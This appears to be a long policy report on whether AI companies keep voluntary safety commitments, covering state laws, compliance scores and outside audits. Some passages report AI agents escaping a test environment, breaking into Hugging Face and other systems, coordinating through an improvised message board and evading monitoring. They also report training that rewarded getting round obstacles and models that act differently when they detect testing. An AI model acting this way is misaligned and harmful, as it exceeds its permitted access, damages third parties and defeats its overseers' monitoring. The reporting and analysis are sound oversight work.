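The companies' lobbying is the best evidence for the opposite view. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that summer, months after promising in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they could not control.

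A company can sincerely make a promise and still object to a particular law, even if that looks hypocritical. SB 1047 would have let the state judge what was unreasonable, whereas the companies had kept that judgement for themselves in Seoul. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill. Anthropic, however, concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

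OpenAI's later proposals tied voluntary promises more directly to weaker state law. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would also give AI companies relief from state rules. That August, in a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Companies choose whether to sign such agreements, so a voluntary promise would have replaced a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month.

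OpenAI changed its position on SB 53, a California law it had opposed, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by August 2026 the company wanted a tougher version of the law. This is evidence that a company can come to support regulation, but the embarrassing incident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than four years of voluntary commitments had.

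Individuals and companies in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that announced in 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The companies that signed the accord therefore have no common position on law.

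Federal attempts to override state AI laws would matter more than any one campaign. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The California Attorney General objected that regulating a fast-changing technology required the flexibility states could offer, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

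A federal law that overrides state AI laws could still regulate developers. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft under negotiation in September 2026 that would have replaced state AI laws but imposed a legal duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might reasonably accept such a law, because no state has the power to block unsafe models. A law that replaced state rules with only voluntary commitments would be much worse.

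### The day of the accord

The promise and a possible law both came up in Washington on 29 September 2026. While Trump was meeting the executives, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, objected.

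The bill would have made several of the industry's promises mandatory. It would have required frontier developers to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The board would also have set enforceable technical standards, which the accord lacks. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves when they could maximise their value instead.

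Cruz's objection is weak evidence that the accord delayed the law. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, as Belmore (2026) explained in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Bills with much more support fail that way. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he was working with two other senators, one of them a Democrat, on a different bill about catastrophic risk. Separate bipartisan talks had also run into trouble before the signing, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

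House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are better evidence. After the White House meeting, he resisted calls for regulation and did not commit Congress to writing a law. According to Roll Call, he talked instead about the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He might well have opposed a law anyway, but the accord gave him an answer to people who wanted one.

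California, New York and Illinois all passed laws while voluntary commitments were in place, so the commitments do not prevent legislation. State legislators had the votes to turn company practice into law. Agreement was much harder to reach in Congress, where a voluntary alternative was more attractive. When legislators already want a law, the commitments probably speed it up by supplying its text. Without that support, they probably make delay easier.

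Companies could clarify their position by saying which bill they would support. If a signatory backed a law that required the accord's audits and set a deadline and a penalty, critics would have much less reason to suspect that it had signed the accord to avoid legislation.

### Whether law would freeze weak practice

A law based on existing company practice may also preserve the weaknesses of that practice. Under SB 53, for example, a developer's loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one had yet seen hundreds of agents attack another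 company when legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm, a change recorded in the Assembly's analysis.

Legislators also tend to drop the hardest requirements. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that California had considered outside audits and a "kill switch" before settling on a narrower law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. Both states therefore require companies to publish their safety rules without requiring those rules to be strict. If a company's framework contains a condition for stopping, SB 53 makes it enforceable only as long as the company keeps it there.

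This gives developers an incentive to write less demanding frameworks, much as platforms cut their commitments before the European disinformation code gained legal force. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in the second month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but a careful lawyer would prefer a framework with fewer absolute promises.

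Legislators can reduce the problem by setting minimum standards that do not depend on what each company writes for itself, and by revising them regularly. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the EU plans to review its code at least every two years. States can also improve on each other's laws, as Illinois did by adding audits to the kind of framework California already required. A federal law that overrode state laws would prevent this. If such a law contained only the accord's four steps and let each company keep its own standards, Illinois could lose the power to require a stricter audit.

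## Do companies keep their promises?

The need for legal enforcement depends partly on how well companies keep their promises without it. The most detailed evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on the eight promises. The average score was 52% of the available points, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

### How the sixteen companies scored

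The researchers took 30 phrases from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company offers rewards to people who report flaws in its models. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Leaks and press reports did not count. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

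Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, and each made 480 decisions. They agreed on 363 of these, or about 76%, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. Small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's one-question lead over Anthropic, therefore mean little.

Wang and colleagues scored the promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, by dividing it into three questions. Three of the companies answered them as follows.

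| Question | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? | Yes. It described measures aimed at protecting weights, including controls that need two people. | Yes. It described how it secures weights on its cloud service. | No evidence |
| Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats? | Yes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one. | No evidence for its Nova models | No evidence |
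| Does it limit access to staff who need it? | No. The policy discussed access controls, but not specifically for weights. | No evidence | No evidence |
| Score | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |

Anthropic lost the point because its policy did not specifically say that it restricted access to its model weights. It would be surprising if the company let all its employees access them.

The sixteen companies averaged 17% on the weight security promise. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which receives all three points in a detailed table. Counting those points would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies on zero, but weight security would still be the lowest-scoring promise. (The overall average also varies between versions of the paper, from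 52% to 54%.) Some of the eleven develop few models of their own, so the promise made little sense for them.

The averages for all eight promises differ widely, partly because some were much easier to satisfy.

| Promise | Average score | What helps explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got the points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. |
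| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five reported tests for severe dangers. |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | All sixteen had joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement with the government. |
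| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every danger on the list. |
| Help with society's large problems | 35% | No company satisfied the question about helping citizens understand AI. |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
| Protect unreleased weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero. |

Companies did best where disclosure also helped them sell. Developers benefit from advertising what their models can do, and fifteen of the sixteen companies also told customers which uses were inappropriate. Developers have less reason to publish a test in which their model helped with a weapon.

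The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Belonging to the Forum could itself earn a company two of the 30 points, but this explains only about 7 percentage points of the gap. The members also included the most prominent developers, which face more questions from journalists and governments. Cohere, which helped write the 2022 joint statement, scored 43%.

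### What a zero means

The study measures what companies disclose, which can differ greatly from what they do. A zero may mean that a company neglected its promise, that it kept the promise without publishing anything about it, or that the researchers missed the relevant page. Only one of the eight promises, the one about reports on models, required the companies to inform the public.

Security concerns may justify withholding some information about how companies protect model weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three points. A company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without revealing details that would help someone evade it.

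A point is limited evidence too, because it relies on the company's own account. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about claims that did not match the text. Salesforce got no point for citing its reward programme for people who find security flaws, because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

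The average of 52% therefore means that, seventeen months after the first seven companies signed, a diligent outsider could confirm about half of the companies' promises from their own documents. It does not mean that they broke the other half. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it did not score the same companies before they signed.

The low score for reporting safety tests is harder to excuse, because keeping that promise requires publishing. Eleven of the sixteen companies got no point for it. Some could argue that their models were too weak to be covered, at least under the July 2023 text. But when eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model, which makes that excuse less convincing for those eight.

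A year after the first commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done to meet them. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders.

### The AI Safety Index

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers fewer companies but looks at more than one set of promises. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, gathered public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey.

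Seven experts then graded each company in each area. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Each judged the companies against an absolute standard, chose how much weight to give each indicator and wrote down their reasons. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI much more capable than today's.

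| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+.

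A company can get a low grade without having broken a promise. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the White House or Seoul commitments, and no company has promised to solve existential safety. Leaving out that area would raise Anthropic's average to about 2.8 on the index's numerical scale, a B-. The finding most relevant to promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

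That finding shows that a simple count of kept promises is incomplete. A company that rewrites its safety framework and follows the new version is keeping its current commitments, even though people who relied on the old version have lost something.

The index has its own weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, because it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation early in 2026. It also chose the panel, which includes Sneha Revanur, whose organisation, Encode, also campaigns for regulation. Each judge's grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one severe judge lowered a company's score. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

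Still, the index put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, as Wang and colleagues had. The two rankings are only partly independent, because both assessments reward companies that publish a lot.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the promised safety frameworks had a fixed deadline of 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

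Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that has since accused OpenAI of breaking California law, released a tracker grading the sixteen original signatories. Ten had not fully kept their promises, and six of those got an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, used the same tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and counted six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

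METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the documents. The British government added more companies to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, bringing the number of signatories to twenty by March 2025. It last updated the page three days before the deadline. The table combines METR's March 2025 list with later events.

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
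| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Only a narrower document by March 2025 | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework by March 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |
| No framework by March 2025, and no full one by mid-2026 | Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

Of the original sixteen companies, six had published nothing or something narrower, which matches the number of F grades. The other ten had probably all published at least a draft by the deadline. That is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty, but six companies missed a clear deadline they had publicly agreed to meet.

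Two of the six were still behind well over a year later. The July 2026 index found that Z.ai had no published framework and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, which requires it to write a framework for the regulator. It may therefore have one that the public cannot read, but the Seoul promise was to publish it.

Recent frameworks and updates are weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because the index links several companies' updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The existence of a framework is also little evidence of its quality. The reviewers complained that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

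### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. In mid-April Google published a six-page card that gave little detail about tests for dangerous abilities.

Google replied that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. Google published the card ahead of that schedule, since it did not declare the model generally available until June.

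In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model at issue.

Neither the 2023 nor the Seoul text sets a date for such a report, so Google could launch the model before publishing one without clearly breaking either commitment. Its defence depends on the word "experimental", which would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers but is weak for a product open to the general public. People who use the model in its first weeks are the most exposed to any undiscovered fault.

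Wang and colleagues' method would not detect this kind of failure, because a report that appears three weeks late gets the same point as one that appears on the day of release. Google had scored 86% on public reporting in their study, which ended three months before the launch.

### xAI's missed deadlines

xAI missed two dates in 2025. It met the Seoul deadline in February only with a draft, which covered unspecified future models that it was not yet developing. In the draft, the company said it would produce a revised version within three months. That made the new deadline 10 May, and xAI let the day pass without comment on its official channels.

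In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, still without a final framework or a model card. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the lack of these documents. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. On 20 August it published the final framework and a model card for Grok 4.

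The final framework was therefore about six months late by the Seoul timetable and three months late by xAI's own. xAI had chosen the May deadline itself, and its wording was not ambiguous. Because of the delay, people spent six weeks using a leading model whose safety tests nobody outside the company could read.

A year after xAI published its framework, the AI Safety Index found no procedure at the company that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. If the reviewers are right, xAI has produced the document it promised in Seoul without the mechanism that was supposed to make the document useful. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company's grades, an F overall and a D for its framework, closely match these findings.

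### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

Google and xAI published documents late. OpenAI's case was more serious. In July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment while attempting tests of their hacking ability and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also reached other outside systems and part of OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the test continue.

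On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

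The *Times* had seen the messages, so the warning is well supported. But the employees spoke anonymously, and it is uncertain whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the agents. An alarm went off in June, and the company did not act on it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, also recounts that independent researchers had found flaws that let them see employees' internal messages, company code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI at first ignored their reports. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company can run a good reward programme and still mishandle a particular report, but the marks could not show how OpenAI treated the people who used its programme.

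OpenAI's reply to the break-in was fuller than Google's or xAI's replies to their critics. In August it published a technical report admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also acknowledged that training might have encouraged the behaviour, since agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting round obstacles in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, 2026) and paused some work on new models while it reviewed its safety practices.

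It is hard to say which joint commitment OpenAI broke. In 2023 it promised to test its models' ability to hack, and it was running such a test when the agents escaped. The companies had promised to protect their model weights from theft, but had not clearly promised to protect other people's computers from their tests. The Seoul commitments call for risk assessments during training only "as appropriate". The lawsuits over the break-in therefore rest on other grounds.

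The AI Safety Index had stopped collecting evidence weeks before the break-in, and had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. A company can do both and still fail to contain its tests. The reviewers did see part of the problem, and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely, and to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers.

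### Which promises companies keep best and worst

Companies have the best record on promises that require them to publish something and give up little. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' abilities, and nearly all the leading American developers had published a safety framework by March 2025. They are less reliable about when they publish and what they include. Google's model card was late and lacked detail, and xAI's safety framework was also late.

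The record is worse for promises about what happens inside the company. Security for model weights and rewards for outside reports had the two lowest scores, and only two companies could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. OpenAI scored zero on that measure. This could have meant only that it hadn't disclosed the information, but the *Times* report suggests that at least two of its employees who worried about safety had too little influence over a test schedule. The report is imperfect evidence about the trust and safety team's authority, because the employees were concerned about monitoring rather than the abuse that such teams usually handle.

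The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the hardest to assess, because each company judges its own models against its own threshold. Outsiders can see only the wording, which four of the leading developers have loosened. A company would have little reason to loosen a limit it never expected to reach, unless it had learned that the limit was badly drawn.

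## Can outsiders check the promises?

Most of the evidence on whether companies keep their promises comes from documents the companies wrote about themselves. Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of the White House promises from such documents, and they could confirm least about how companies protect their model weights. To find out more, an outsider has to examine a company's models and records and talk to its staff. METR did this several times in 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, but people disagree about who should be allowed to audit them.

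### What a public report leaves out

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In its February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company supported this partly with an internal survey of how staff used the model, but published only a summary of the answers. METR (2026), which had seen some non-public material, found that the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

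The miscount was a small error, but a reader with only the summary could hardly have found it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on other nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons, relying on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. Based only on what Anthropic presented, METR would probably have disagreed. A company can therefore be right about its model and still publish an inadequate case for its conclusion.

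### What an outside examiner needs

To check a company's promise to watch its AI agents during every test, an examiner would need to see the alarm records, ask the staff on duty what they did when an alarm went off, and perhaps set one off to see what happens. The examiner should also choose which weeks to look at, because the company could pick good ones. For much the same reason, when the Federal Trade Commission tightened its order against Facebook in 2019, it required the outside assessor to gather evidence independently.

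The examiner also needs written criteria before the work begins. Two examiners could disagree about whether monitoring is "adequate", but they would probably agree about whether someone had answered every alarm within ten minutes. When Anthropic let METR into its offices, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

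Outsiders' freedom to publish matters most when their findings are unfavorable, since companies rarely object to favorable ones. If a company can block a report, the public cannot tell whether the lack of one means that nobody investigated or that an investigation found a problem.

Finally, an examiner's pay should not depend on its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no money from Anthropic for its largest study of the company, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's fees. But it still needs access, and it acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could make future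 access harder to get.

### Testing, auditing and reviewing

METR does three different jobs, though people often call any outside examination an audit. It tests models to see what they can do, examines companies' controls to see whether they work, and reviews risk reports to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A favourable result from one job is weak evidence about the others, because a model could do well in every test while the company's controls didn't work.

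In September 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days of API access and could see the model's written reasoning. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary in the model's system card is therefore an outsider's interpretation of evidence that came mostly from Anthropic.

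Testing also has a limit that better access would not remove. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges, but an AI evaluator may miss an ability by asking the wrong question. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. In research that Rost cites, their detection accuracy was nearly 80%.

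This problem affects audits of controls less, because the examiner looks at the company's procedures as well as the model. In October 2026 METR reported that, in a three-week exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working systems, but METR had not verified this. OpenAI also said in a post that month, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

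METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found several new weaknesses. Both companies employ many capable security staff, so this is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses insiders miss. A second exercise would show whether the fixes worked.

Reviewing a risk report is quicker, but the reviewer depends heavily on what the company has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

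A company's veto weakens a review even when it goes unused, because readers cannot tell whether the company blocked other reviews. A dishonest company could also mislead reviewers who see only its own account. METR admitted in 2025, after an earlier review of this kind, that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most thorough study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR got better access than it had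 expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

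METR also considered informal polls in which employees judged, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated these impressions as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait a long time for the training run, and the experiment may fail. A company that reported only its employees' impressions could give a very misleading picture without lying.

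The study let METR check what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but one that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By METR's calculation from the private figures, one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

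The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' study, saying that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

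METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have hastened this statement, though Anthropic might have been about to make it anyway.

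Without METR, outsiders would probably not have learned that the public and private versions differed. But the models were almost four months old by the time METR published its review, and Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious as AI shortens the time between models.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions and list in general terms what was missing. The list includes forecasts, estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement "much more than would be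 ideal".

Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That division is one of the best available measures of the company's priorities, and outsiders still cannot compare it with what the company says.

Companies have several reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to its safety work, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. METR reported, without endorsing the reasoning, that Anthropic made the redactions to stop rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's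 work harder to check.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold some details, such as exactly where a company's monitoring fails. The case for withholding information that could help rivals is harder to judge. If faster AI development is dangerous, helping competitors speed up is dangerous too, but the same information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic. An outsider cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest led to a particular redaction.

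Sharing secrets with outside examiners increases the risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had earlier that year stolen one of its access keys for public models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably worry about sharing its most valuable research with a small non-profit.

These are reasons to keep evidence from the public, but not from every other examiner. A second evaluator could read the unredacted study under the same security rules and publish whether it agreed with METR. Congress could also ask for the full version. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

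### Who may audit under the accord

The White House accord requires each company to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator but does not define either term. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not set out who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two companies could both keep the promise even if one audit was far more rigorous than the other. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits and could gain business from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

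Desai gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to examine only a narrow set of controls and issues a favourable report. Customers may read the report as approval of the whole system. The problem is worse if the firm also helped to design the controls, because it is assessing its own work. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, state what they left out and have someone else review the quality of their work.

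Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows how hard independence will be to define. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has the staff and experience to examine a large company's procedures, but it also has a business helping clients use Claude, and the two companies announced a joint group for that purpose in December 2025. Accenture might have to choose between the two roles under a strict independence rule, but the accord does not require it to disclose the relationship.

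*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

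Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR's team published its findings on the August report. Those findings count against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The objection about power still holds. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

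Strict rules on independence would also exclude many of the few people who know how to evaluate a frontier model, because they have worked for, applied to or made friends at the companies that build them. Desai's own profession has clearer rules on independence but less experience with such models. She accepts that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified for the whole job, which suggests that a good audit would need both.

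### What accountants learned from Enron

Company auditors faced a similar dispute after Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid the firm $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so if the firm challenged the accounts, it risked losing much more than the audit fee. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The table lists the Act's main rules for auditors, along with the published audit opinion, which investors already received before the Act.

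| Rule for auditors of listed companies | Would it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| The auditor may not also keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit. | Yes. A firm that designs a developer's safety controls should not audit them. |
| Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor. | Yes. The accord already calls for a suitable board committee, but only gives it the job of receiving reports and seeing that the company acts on them. |
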